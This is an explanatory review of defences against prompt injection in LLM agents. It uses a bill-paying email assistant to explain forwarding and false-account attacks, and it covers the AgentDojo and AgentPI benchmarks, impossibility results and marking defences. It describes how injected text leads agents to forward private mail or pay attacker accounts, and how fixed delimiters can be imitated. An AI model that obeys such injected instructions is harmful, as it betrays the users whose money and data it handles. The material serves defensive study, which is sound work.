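# Trade-offs between trustworthiness, utility and latency in defences against prompt injection

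## What prompt injection is and how its defences are compared

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker hides or places instructions in text that the model will read. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define the attack as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example to override the rules that a developer has set for a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or shared document, and the model reads it while working for an honest user who does not know it is there.

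Indirect prompt injection became a practical worry once developers gave LLMs tools. A malicious web page may lead a chatbot to write something false, but it can make an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account forward emails and move money. Researchers have proposed many defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 papers up to October 2025 and found that no defence it tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

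People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by who controls the input. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user and the request itself is harmful, so the model only has to refuse it. In indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the assistant has to read contaminated content, such as an email, to carry it out. Much of the difficulty with defences arises because refusing blocks the attack but leaves the user's task undone.

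### The agent loop

An agent is an LLM run in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to pay the bill in the latest email. Wang and colleagues break the loop into six steps, and the assistant would go through them like this:

1. The model receives the system prompt, which the developer wrote, and the user's request.
2. Some agents fetch background material from a database. This one has no need to.
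3. The model may reason in writing about what to do. It has to find the bill before it can pay it.
4. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here the call asks for the latest email.
5. Ordinary software around the model executes the call.
6. The email comes back as an observation, the software adds it to everything the model has read so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

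On the second pass the model finds the amount and the account number in the email and writes a call to the payment tool. On the third it has nothing left to do, so it writes a short reply to the user instead of a tool call, and the run ends.

He and colleagues put the loop into notation, which makes the weak spot easy to see. Slightly simplified, the model at step t works from a context

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

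where s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, the a's are the model's own earlier actions and the o's are the observations that came back. The attacker cannot edit s, u or the past actions, and can write only into some of the o's. But the model receives Hₜ whole. And because each context contains all the earlier observations, an injection that enters at one step stays in front of the model for the rest of the run. An email that the assistant reads at the start can cause a harmful tool call ten steps later.

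Conventional programs try to keep code and data apart. A banking program, for example, reads the amount from one field and the account number from another, and doesn't execute text in the memo field. Where programmers failed to ensure this separation, attacks such as SQL injection followed, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. An LLM receives instructions and data in the same input. Developers label the different parts, but the labels are text too, and nothing forces the model to treat them as boundaries. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, trace indirect injection to this missing boundary. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of the input against one another as it produces each word, can shift weight away from the system prompt and towards the attacker's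 text.

Better labels alone would not solve the problem, because a bill is itself an instruction from a stranger. It requests a certain sum in a certain account by a certain day, and the user wants the assistant to act on that request. The assistant has to follow this part of the email and disregard the rest, and it can distinguish the two only by what the user intended.

### One bill, two attacks

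An attacker could exploit this errand in at least two ways. In one, the forwarding attack, the email contains a bill and an instruction to forward the user's private mail to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant makes a tool call that the user never asked for, whether or not it also pays the bill.

In the false-account attack, the email contains the attacker's account number but no instructions beyond those in any bill. The assistant reads the email, fills in the number and pays. It makes the tool calls the user wanted, in the right order, but with one wrong parameter.

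Choi and colleagues similarly distinguish instruction injection, which makes the agent do the attacker's task instead of the user's, from what they call agent data injection, in which the agent continues the user's task using data that the attacker controls. The attacks in their experiments are narrower than simply inserting a false number, because the injected text imitates trusted data that normally comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address. Wang and colleagues use the term "parameter manipulation" for attacks that change a value, such as an account number, while the agent is copying it from an observation into its next tool call.

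Some evidence suggests that false information is harder to resist than a blatant command. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests of LLMs that draft compliance documents. Injections that told the model a piece of information was wrong and needed changing succeeded close to 100% of the time against most models, and nearly half the time against the most robust one, Claude Sonnet. The percentages may not apply to paying bills, but the suggested explanation, that a correction looks like something an ordinary user would write, probably does. The paper recommends checking facts against more than one source. For the bill, that could mean comparing the account number with the one the user paid last month, if there was an earlier payment.

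### Where defences act

Wang and colleagues sort defences by the point at which they intervene:

- A text-level defence screens, marks or rewrites the text going into or out of the model, for example by flagging the email before the model reads it.
- A model-level defence changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or reads its internal signals while it runs.
- An execution-level defence checks or restricts the agent's tool calls, data flows or plan, for example by stopping the call that would forward the mail between steps 4 and 5.

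By their count, 18 of the 41 defences work on the text, 16 on the execution and only 7 on the model.

Other researchers classify defences differently. In *AutoDojo*, a benchmark whose attacks adapt to each defence, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) divide them into prompt-level, filter-based and system-level designs. Most of their prompt-level and filter-based defences would count as text-level in the survey. The two schemes disagree about SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow an injection. The survey puts SecAlign at model level because it alters the weights. Ma and colleagues put it at system level, alongside software that enforces permissions, because it constrains what the agent may do by training it to ignore instructions in data. Yet they class another training method, which teaches models to give priority to messages from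 more privileged sources, as prompt-level. The meaning of a finding that system-level defences performed well therefore depends on which methods the paper includes in that category. Natanzi and Tang use a finer scheme, with eleven kinds of defence that range from data governance to incident response.

The survey's division is useful in practice because it follows what an operator can change. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can filter the text and check the tool calls, but it generally cannot retrain the weights or inspect the model as it runs.

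### The measures

To score a run, researchers ask two yes-or-no questions: did the agent complete the user's task, and did it complete the attacker's? A clean run contains no injection, so only the question about the user's task applies. The standard measures follow:

- Attack success rate = attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task ÷ all attacked runs
- Benign utility = clean runs in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all clean runs
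- Utility under attack = attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all attacked runs
- Relative time = time taken with the defence ÷ time taken by the same agent without it
- Relative tokens = tokens used with the defence ÷ tokens used by the same agent without it

Tokens are the word fragments in which an LLM reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them. Wang and colleagues count input and output tokens separately. Their undefended agent used about 4,507 input tokens and 466 output tokens, so a defence at 200% on both would use roughly 9,000 and 930. Defences that use more tokens often take more time too, but a second model that checks the email while the agent is busy with something else adds tokens and hardly any waiting.

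Papers define utility under attack differently. He and colleagues count an attacked run towards utility whenever the agent finishes the user's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, also require the agent to do so "without any adversarial side effects". An assistant that pays the bill but also forwards the mail counts towards utility only under the looser definition. Under that definition, utility under attack and attack success rate can add up to more than 100%. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested an undefended agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and measured 50% utility under attack and a 58% attack success rate, so the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in some runs.

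Attack success rate is the number papers report most often, but it means little by itself. As an illustration, three imaginary agents each run the bill errand ten times, five with a clean email and five with the forwarding attack.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Refuses every request | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
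| Stops whenever it detects an injection | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect security score but is useless. It is also very fast, so measuring latency alongside security would only make it look better. It would score zero on benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack.

Only utility under attack reveals the weakness of the agent that stops on detection. That agent pays every clean bill and never forwards any mail, but anyone who can email the user can prevent a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore suggest reading utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service, meaning attacks that aim only to stop a system from working. The undefended agent paid four bills and forwarded the mail three times. If every attacked run ended in at least one of these outcomes, two runs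 ended in both, and the agent's utility under attack drops from 80% to 40% on the stricter definition.

All of these figures need to be compared with the undefended agent's, because an agent may fail at a task even without an attack or a defence. The GPT-4o agent that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested completed 83% of clean tasks with no defence, so a defence that scores 80% has lowered utility by only three percentage points. Ma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.3% for a standard fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that agent would appear to work very well. Weak models can also look safe because, as Debenedetti and colleagues noticed in 2024, they often fail at the attacker's task even when they follow the injection.

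None of these numbers measures explainability, which is the ability to say why a defence allowed or blocked an action. Wang and colleagues treat explainability, along with security, as part of trustworthiness, and assess it from the design of each defence.

### AgentDojo

Results from different papers can be compared only if the papers ran the same test, and often they did not. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) says that a practitioner cannot rank two injection defences without rerunning both. It found only 19 papers that reported both an attack success rate and a utility figure under the same attack.

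The closest thing to a common test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024. It simulates four small worlds: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each world has a state, such as the messages in the inbox or the money in the account, and the four worlds have a total of 74 tools that read or change it. One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, which is almost the same as the errand described above.

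The worlds also contain placeholders where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, such as the body of an email or a hotel review. For every user task, the designers recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it, which they use to place injections where the agent will come across them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the injection sits inside realistic content rather than being added to the end of a tool's reply.

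After each AgentDojo run, a short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task by examining its answer and comparing the state of the environment before and after. A similar program checks the attacker's task. AgentDojo doesn't use an LLM as the judge, as some other benchmarks do, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. It reports the results as benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate. These three standard measures don't include time or tokens, so researchers who care about delay have to record it themselves.

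AgentDojo creates test cases by pairing each user task with every attacker task in the same environment. The original release had 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, lists 949 for version 1.2.1.

| World | User tasks (2024) | Attacker tasks (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
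| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All of the growth is in Workspace, whose share of the pairs rose from 38% to 59%. An average over all pairs in a recent paper therefore gives office tasks much more weight than one from 2024, so the two are not strictly comparable. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the UK government's version of the test, by default replaces Workspace with its own enlarged suite.

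Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in the benchmark's scoring. Some injections overwrite content that the agent needs. In a bill-paying task, for example, the injection can replace the items and amounts due, so even an agent that ignores the attacker cannot complete the task. Other checks are too strict. One Slack task asks the agent to send a summary to a colleague and requires the colleague's inbox to gain exactly one message, so a correct summary followed by a stray second message counts as a failure. After they fixed such cases, utility under attack for an undefended GPT-4o agent rose from 61% to 72%. This 11-point increase is larger than many of the differences that papers report between defences, so a small gap in utility under attack on the original version deserves little weight.

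The tasks are also short. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark, reports that AgentDojo tasks average about three steps and that tasks in two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, have only one. AgentDojo also clears the agent's context between tasks, so it cannot measure injections that take effect only when the user asks for something else.

The choice of attacks matters more for comparing defences. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools required for the user's task are sufficient for the attacker's task in only 17% of cases. In the other 83%, the attacker needs an additional tool, and a defence can block the attack by withholding that tool, without recognising the injection. This can stop the forwarding attack, because paying a bill does not require sending mail, but not the false-account attack, which uses the payment tool that the user's request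 requires. A defence can reduce the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero and still let the agent pay the wrong account, because AgentDojo hardly tests this second kind of attack. It formulates each attacker task as an instruction to the agent, and Wang and colleagues found no attacks in AgentDojo or the four other benchmarks they reviewed that were tailored to what the agent was reading and deciding at the time.

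## The claim that no tested defence achieves all three goals

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, to supply the tailored attacks that AgentDojo lacks, and ran well-known defences on it. They concluded in February 2026 that no single approach can achieve high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency together. The abstract of their survey presents this as a result of the experiment, but much of the reasoning is in an appendix and draws on the 41 papers they had collected.

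### The argument

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues identify a drawback of each main design. If a person writes the agent's permissions or approves its actions, the system is secure and someone can explain each decision, at least as long as the person makes no mistakes. But the agent has to wait for that person. Isolation avoids this wait. The developer either keeps the planning component away from text that strangers may have written or has ordinary code carry out the plan. Wang and colleagues credit these designs with security and speed, but the agent can do less. Developers can also reword the prompt, train the model, or have a second LLM assist the first. The agent then stays flexible and quick, but its security depends on a model behaving as expected, which nobody can guarantee.

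The argument is most persuasive when one asks who or what makes the decision. For example, a user may tell an assistant to pay the bill in the latest email, which contains an account number. The user could decide whether to send money there, but may be asleep. A rule could be applied instantly, and its author could say exactly what it forbids, but it was written before the email arrived, so it has to allow unfamiliar accounts or block them all. A model could read the email and weigh the details, but the attacker may have written some of them, and models make mistakes.

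This is a good reason to expect a trade-off, but it doesn't prove that one exists. A system could let a rule handle familiar accounts and ask the user only about new ones. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for future work, in which agents would ask a person only about actions that are both high-stakes and uncertain. They also write in the appendix that there is "currently" no perfect defence, which is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

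### What the 41 papers add

Wang and colleagues found the papers by searching Google Scholar with three queries, ending their search on 20 October 2025. By their count, 33 of the 41 defences need computation beyond the agent's own, and 34 cannot handle context-dependent tasks, in which the right next action depends on what the agent reads during the task. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that most of the defences are slow and that most fail at tasks as ordinary as paying an emailed bill.

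The count of 33 is weaker evidence of delay than it appears. It includes 18 defences that call another LLM, five that run a small trained model, three that probe the agent's internal signals and one that needs a code interpreter. In the survey's table, the other six are four methods that fine-tune the model and two marked "other". Fine-tuning takes computation once, before anyone uses the agent, so it need not slow down a run. A small classifier may add very little delay.

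Wang and colleagues arrived at the count of 34 by reading the defences' designs rather than running them. They reason that most defences accept instructions only from the user's prompt, so an agent that has to follow a configuration file, for example, could not do so. Their table marks seven defences as able to handle context-dependent tasks and five more as able to do so with a person's help. The 34 appear to include those five.

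Their own experiment suggests that these ratings predict utility poorly. They rated delimiters, which mark outside text, as unable to support context-dependent tasks, yet agents with delimiters completed about as many AgentPI tasks as undefended agents did. They rated Progent, which enforces permissions on tool calls, as able to support such tasks, but utility fell sharply when agents used it.

### AgentPI

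AgentPI has 200 samples, ten for each combination of five types of context-dependent task and four domains (banking, travel, office work and Slack). Each task type has a matching attack. The agents have 66 tools between them, and the observations that carry the injections average about 280 tokens.

| Task type | Example of a request | What the attacker tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Using a named tool | Check that a refund has arrived and transfer the same amount to savings | The tool the agent calls (action switching) |
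| Filling in a parameter | Send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | The value the agent copies or calculates (parameter manipulation) |
| Following a condition | Transfer money only if the balance exceeds $5,000 | The fact on which the condition depends (branch divergence) |
| Comparing or calculating | Give a rebate to the client who made the largest payment | The result of the comparison (reasoning corruption) |
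| Acting on delegated authority | Read a code in a payment record and use it to cancel the payment | What the agent does with that authority (delegation exploitation) |

The balance task shows why some of these attacks are hard to stop. The account record gives a balance of $100, but the attacker has put a false claim in a free-text description in the same observation. If the agent accepts the claim, it makes the transfer. A defence that compares this tool call with the user's request won't flag it, because the user did ask for a transfer under that condition. The agent should have relied on the bank's figure instead of the description. Action switching is cruder: in the published example, the attacker orders the agent to use a different tool, much as in older benchmarks.

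Wang and colleagues measured attack success rate, benign utility, time and tokens, but not utility under attack. A defence that abandons the user's task whenever it detects an injection would therefore score no worse for doing so. Each attack type also has only 40 samples, so the usual margin of error for a success rate near 50% would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### Results on GPT-4o-mini

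The experiment covered four text-level and four execution-level defences. At the text level, delimiters mark the outside text, paraphrasing rewrites it, the instruction method warns the model about it, and the sandwich method repeats the user's request after it. At the execution level, the tool filter limits the agent to tools that seem necessary for the user's request, Task Shield and MELON check tool calls with additional model runs, and Progent enforces permissions on tool calls.

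The table gives each defence's cost as a percentage of the undefended agent's.

| Defence | Level | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Execution | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| Tool filter | Execution | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Delimiters | Text | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Instruction | Text | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Text | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Sandwich | Text | 105% | 107% | 102% |
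| MELON | Execution | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Task Shield | Execution | 311% | 178% | 274% |

The text-level defences added almost no overhead and left utility close to the undefended agent's, but they stopped few attacks. Progent and MELON reduced action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero, but MELON almost doubled the running time and Progent's benign utility fell below 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the short running times of Progent and the tool filter to early refusal, which ends a run before the agent has finished the task. But Progent's token use rose slightly, so early refusal may not fully explain the short running times.

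The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of the remaining attacks. According to the main text, Progent and MELON brought no significant improvement against parameter manipulation, branch divergence or reasoning corruption. But a summary of the same results gives figures of below 50% with defences and more than 70% without for attacks on the agent's logic, meaning the last two types. If these are attack success rates, the defences lowered them by at least 20 percentage points, or eight of the 40 samples of each type. That would be a clear improvement, but an agent that falls for anything close to half of such attacks is still not secure.

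A smaller discrepancy is that the paper reports evaluating nine defences but names eight and tabulates costs for eight.

None of this shows that any of the eight defences achieves all three goals. But Wang and colleagues never say how high utility must be, or how low latency, for a defence to pass. This hardly matters for Task Shield, which takes 311% of the normal time, or for Progent, with its failed tasks, but it would matter a great deal for a defence that lost five points of utility and took a quarter longer.

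### How well the experiment supports the argument

The experiment leaves out most of the designs that the appendix discusses. Wang and colleagues tested no model-level defence, although seven of their 41 papers describe one. They also tested no system that waits for human approval and no isolation design such as CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data. All four text-level defences they tested alter the prompt, so the experiment also omits filters that detect injections, which 11 of the papers cover.

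The experimental results that bear on the argument partly contradict it. Wang and colleagues list separating instructions from data in the input among the secure and fast designs, but delimiters, which are one way of doing this, gave little protection. Wang and colleagues also list LLM assistants among the designs with low latency, but the two slowest defences they ran, Task Shield and MELON, rely on additional LLM calls. These results contradict the claim that each design achieves two goals and misses the third. They are still consistent with the conclusion that no tested defence achieves all three, because delimiters were less secure and LLM assistants slower than the argument says.

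The choice of model is another weakness. Wang and colleagues ran everything on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that they called state of the art among OpenAI's models for agents. A weak model can harm a defence as well as the agent, because some defences have a model write the rules that software then enforces. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) had 15 open-weight models, most of them small, write policies for Progent, and the policies from 14 of them let attacks through. This finding concerns security, whereas Progent's problem on AgentPI was utility, but a stronger model might well write policies that block fewer legitimate actions.

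Even with the same model, results vary between test set-ups. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini and wrote context-dependent tasks with matching attacks. In their tests, the sandwich defence used 14 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured an increase of a few per cent. MELON used 1.27 times as many tokens in one set of tests and roughly twice as many in the other. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, it kept attack success to 1.6%, with a clean utility of 65%. The two groups used different tasks, so both could be right, but a single benchmark is evidently not enough to establish how secure a defence is or how many tokens it uses.

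Rerunning AgentPI would help, but according to Weng and colleagues it was not released. The experiment also did not measure explainability, which Wang and colleagues judged from the papers. They found that 17 defences trace or restrict which inputs can cause an action, and seven rely on explicit policies. One of the remaining 17 relies on the user to grant access, and the survey's table lists no method of explanation for the other 16. The experiment therefore could not have shown that any of the eight defences was trustworthy in the survey's sense, even if one had scored well on security, utility and speed.

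There is no sign of a revised version, which might have dealt with some of these problems. Wang's web page, whose latest entry dates from March 2026, lists the survey only as a preprint.

### None tested, none existing, none possible

The abstract says that no single approach "can" achieve all three goals. This could mean that none of the tested defences does, that no existing defence does, or that no defence ever will. These claims need different evidence, but readers who accept the weakest can easily assume the strongest is also true.

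The experiment gives reasonably good support to the claim that none of its eight defences achieves all three goals, despite the missing thresholds and the inconsistent text. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, strengthens the case considerably. It converts three existing tests of agent ability into injection tests, covering a personal assistant that works across many apps, customer service, and command-line work. It uses models from five families, including GPT and Claude, and optimises the attacks instead of writing them once. Alongside MELON, it tests two isolation designs, CaMeL and DRIFT, and Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. These cover much of what the survey left out.

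No defence consistently combined strong utility with strong security. This result is more damaging than the survey's, because a defence that cannot achieve two goals together cannot achieve all three, however fast it is. A defence could still work well in one setting and badly in another, which may be enough for a company with a single narrow application.

The MetaPI study also changes what counts as an attack. Wang and colleagues now ask who owns a piece of text and what that owner may decide. A company may change the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays the new amount has not fallen for an injection, even if the bill is dishonest. The agent has fallen for one if it pays an amount changed by an unrelated email. Under this rule, some attacks that AgentPI calls parameter manipulation would count as ordinary false data, depending on who wrote the false entry. A defence against injection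 can hardly be blamed when a biller overcharges, although the user still loses the money.

**None existing.** The survey cannot establish this claim, because its literature search ended in October 2025 and researchers have since published several candidates. ARGUS is the best documented of them. Before the agent takes any action that changes something, ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports that action. Weng and colleagues tested it on 320 attacked samples:

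| | No defence | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Benign utility | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Utility under attack | 38.4% | 34.1% |
| Relative tokens | 100% | 124% |

ARGUS comes close to being a counterexample by the survey's own measures. The benchmark has 40 underlying tasks, so the loss of benign utility probably amounts to two tasks. ARGUS also records the evidence that led to each action, which should make its decisions easier to explain than a classifier's score.

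When an injection was present, an agent with ARGUS completed only about a third of its tasks, slightly fewer than the agent without it. Stopping the attacker is valuable, but the users mostly did not get what they asked for. The paper also reports tokens, not elapsed time. Because ARGUS may call several LLM-based checkers in turn before it releases an action, the delay could be much larger than 24%. The inventors of ARGUS also designed the benchmark. Independent tests that measure elapsed time and use stronger models would show whether ARGUS achieves all three goals.

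*LTBD* (2026), a much lighter candidate, leaves the model unchanged and trains only four delimiter embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the boundary markers inside the model. It reports strong robustness, preserved utility and negligible overhead. That would meet the survey's goals apart from explainability, since a learned marker doesn't show why the model followed one sentence and ignored another. Ordinary delimiters did so badly on AgentPI that these results need testing on agents with context-dependent tasks.

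By contrast, Xu and colleagues' CapLite fits the survey's argument almost perfectly. Before the agent reads any tool result, it must commit to every action that changes something. CapLite then allows an action only if the user's request states what and whom it affects. Injected text cannot add a payment or redirect one, and the agent uses fewer tokens than it would without the defence. But if the user says only "pay the bill in the latest email", CapLite would have to block the payment because the request doesn't include the account number. Utility under attack was 29.0%, close to CaMeL's 27.2%. It may be low partly because the agents ran on small models, which would fail many tasks even without the defence.

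Wang and colleagues do not prove that achieving all three goals is impossible, and the future research they suggest would make little sense if they believed it was. Other researchers published impossibility results for prompt injection in 2026, but these are narrower than their titles suggest.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, cannot at once be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, with scores below a threshold τ counting as safe, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. Leaving safe prompts unchanged means that D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ, and continuity means that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Take a sequence of safe prompts that approaches a prompt z with f(z) = τ. The wrapper leaves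 every prompt in the sequence unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged. The model's response to z is then unsafe, because f(z) is not below τ.

The proof is sound for such wrappers, but its three properties differ from the survey's three goals and do not include latency. A single prompt exactly on the threshold is a small failure. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that harm rises steeply beyond the threshold. Their theorem does not apply to trained models, hard blocklists, output filters, human review or defences that block tool calls.

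Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, look inside the model. They ask how well an ideal observer could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, for example, the observer would be wrong 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero, and Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

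Their proof of overlap is straightforward for individual words, which the model initially represents the same way whoever wrote them. They assume the overlap for later stages of processing, when the model has taken context into account. Even if that assumption is right, the theorem rules out perfection but not a very low error rate. They also explicitly exclude systems in which outside software authorises the tool calls, which is how many execution-level defences work.

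*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an argument that is harder to avoid, because it depends on what an agent can know rather than how it is built. Suppose an email says that the electricity company has changed its bank account. In one world the company wrote the email, and in another an attacker did, but everything the agent can see or check is the same in both. The agent must then pay with the same probability p in both worlds. At p = 0.9 it pays 90% of the genuine bills and 90% of the fraudulent ones, and lowering p to 0.1 stops most of the fraud but also most of the legitimate payments. For this pair of cases, the attack success rate equals the share of genuine bills paid, so no defence can reduce one without reducing the other unless the agent gets more evidence.

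How often an agent faces such a pair depends on what it can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, though they expect them to become more common as agents grow more autonomous. They also count the budget for checking as part of the agent's situation. Checking could add delay, because an assistant that asked the user about the new account would have to wait for an answer. Other checks are quick. If the electricity company signs its emails cryptographically, software can confirm the sender almost at once, although this doesn't help with bills from companies that don't sign theirs.

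## The case for screening and marking the input text

The case for defending an agent by screening or marking its input text is mostly practical. A company that rents a closed model cannot retrain it, and redesigning an agent around permissions takes engineering work and may limit what the agent can do. But any company can change the text it sends to the model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) makes this argument for filtering, but presents it as a short- to medium-term option because well-trained models may eventually offer stronger protection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) adds that filters built on general-purpose LLMs improve as those LLMs improve. Text-level defences can also be fast. On AgentPI, agents with altered prompts took 94% to 105% of the usual time.

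### Marking outside text

Marking shows the model which parts of its input come from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper from Microsoft, describe three versions. In each, the developer explains the marks in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The versions change an email in different ways:

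- Delimiting puts a symbol before the email and another after it.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "Amount due 120 euros" becomes "Amount^due^120^euros".
- Encoding converts the whole email to base64, a standard scheme that represents text as a string of letters and digits. The model has to decode it while reading.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a warning in the system prompt hardly helped, and delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it to about 3% and encoding to 0%. Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

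The attacks were easy to resist by today's standards, and an attack counted as successful only if the keyword completely replaced the summary. Still, the ranking of the three versions matters, because Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters at all. An attacker who learns the system prompt can imitate a fixed boundary, so they recommend a new random marker for every call. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 30, an attacker has about a one in 24 million chance of guessing it. Many later comparisons, including AgentPI, test only delimiters, so the poor results they report are weak evidence against datamarking or encoding.

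Nobody is quite sure why marking works. Hines and colleagues suppose that it makes the boundary between instructions and data more obvious to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's version, which inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The paper suggests that this works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model into unfamiliar word fragments. If so, marking only makes the model worse at recognising certain attacks as instructions, without teaching it to distrust outside text.

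Breaking up the text could also cause errors when an agent pays bills. A marker every eight characters would split a ten-digit account number, and datamarking would split a number written in groups of four. The agent would have to remove the marks correctly before filling in the payment. The Google team checked quality on summarisation, and Hines and colleagues checked it on tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. None of these tasks requires copying a long number into a tool call.

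Sandwiching leaves the outside text unchanged and repeats the user's request. In an agent, this usually happens after every tool result, as in the tests by Weng and colleagues. The repetition keeps a request such as "pay the bill in the latest email" close to the point where the model decides what to do next. Shi and colleagues tested sandwiching on AgentDojo with an agent built on GPT-4.1. Utility under attack rose from 64% to 76%, matching the best version of their own defence. But at least one of four standard attacks still succeeded in 30% of cases, down from 55%.

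### Learned markers

People choose symbols and warnings by guesswork. Someone with access to the model can instead search for better markers by adding new tokens and training only their embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, put five such tokens in front of the entire input. They began with 51,000 examples of instructions, left half of them clean and planted injections in the rest. For each example they recorded y, the answer that the undefended model gave to the clean version. Training then adjusted the five embeddings, t, to minimise

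−log p(y | t, x)

where x is the input with or without an injection. This quantity is small when the model is likely to answer as if the injection were not there. The training took an hour on four high-end graphics processors.

Chen and colleagues tested the tokens on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On SEP, a benchmark with 9,100 different injections, the tokens reduced average attack success from about 80% to 4%, while sandwiching reduced it only to 64%. In a standard comparison, a judge preferred the models' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about 30% of the time, with or without the tokens. On InjecAgent, which involves tool calls, average attack success fell from 27% to 5%. The exception was Qwen2.5, where 16% of attacks succeeded with the tokens, compared with 12% with sandwiching.

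The learned embeddings are very different from those of ordinary words. On Llama 3.1, the absolute values in a learned embedding sum to about 4,300, compared with 34 for a typical token. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no written warning could have the same effect. When developers trust the content, they can leave the tokens out and use the original model unchanged.

LTBD uses four tokens and ties them to the boundaries. Two enclose the user's request and two enclose the outside text. The training data are similar, but the loss has a second term:

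L = −log p(y⁺) − 0.3 log σ(0.1 [log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the model's usual answer to the clean input, y⁻ is its answer when the injection misleads it, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term makes the usual answer likely, and the second makes it more likely than the hijacked one. Only the first term applies to clean examples.

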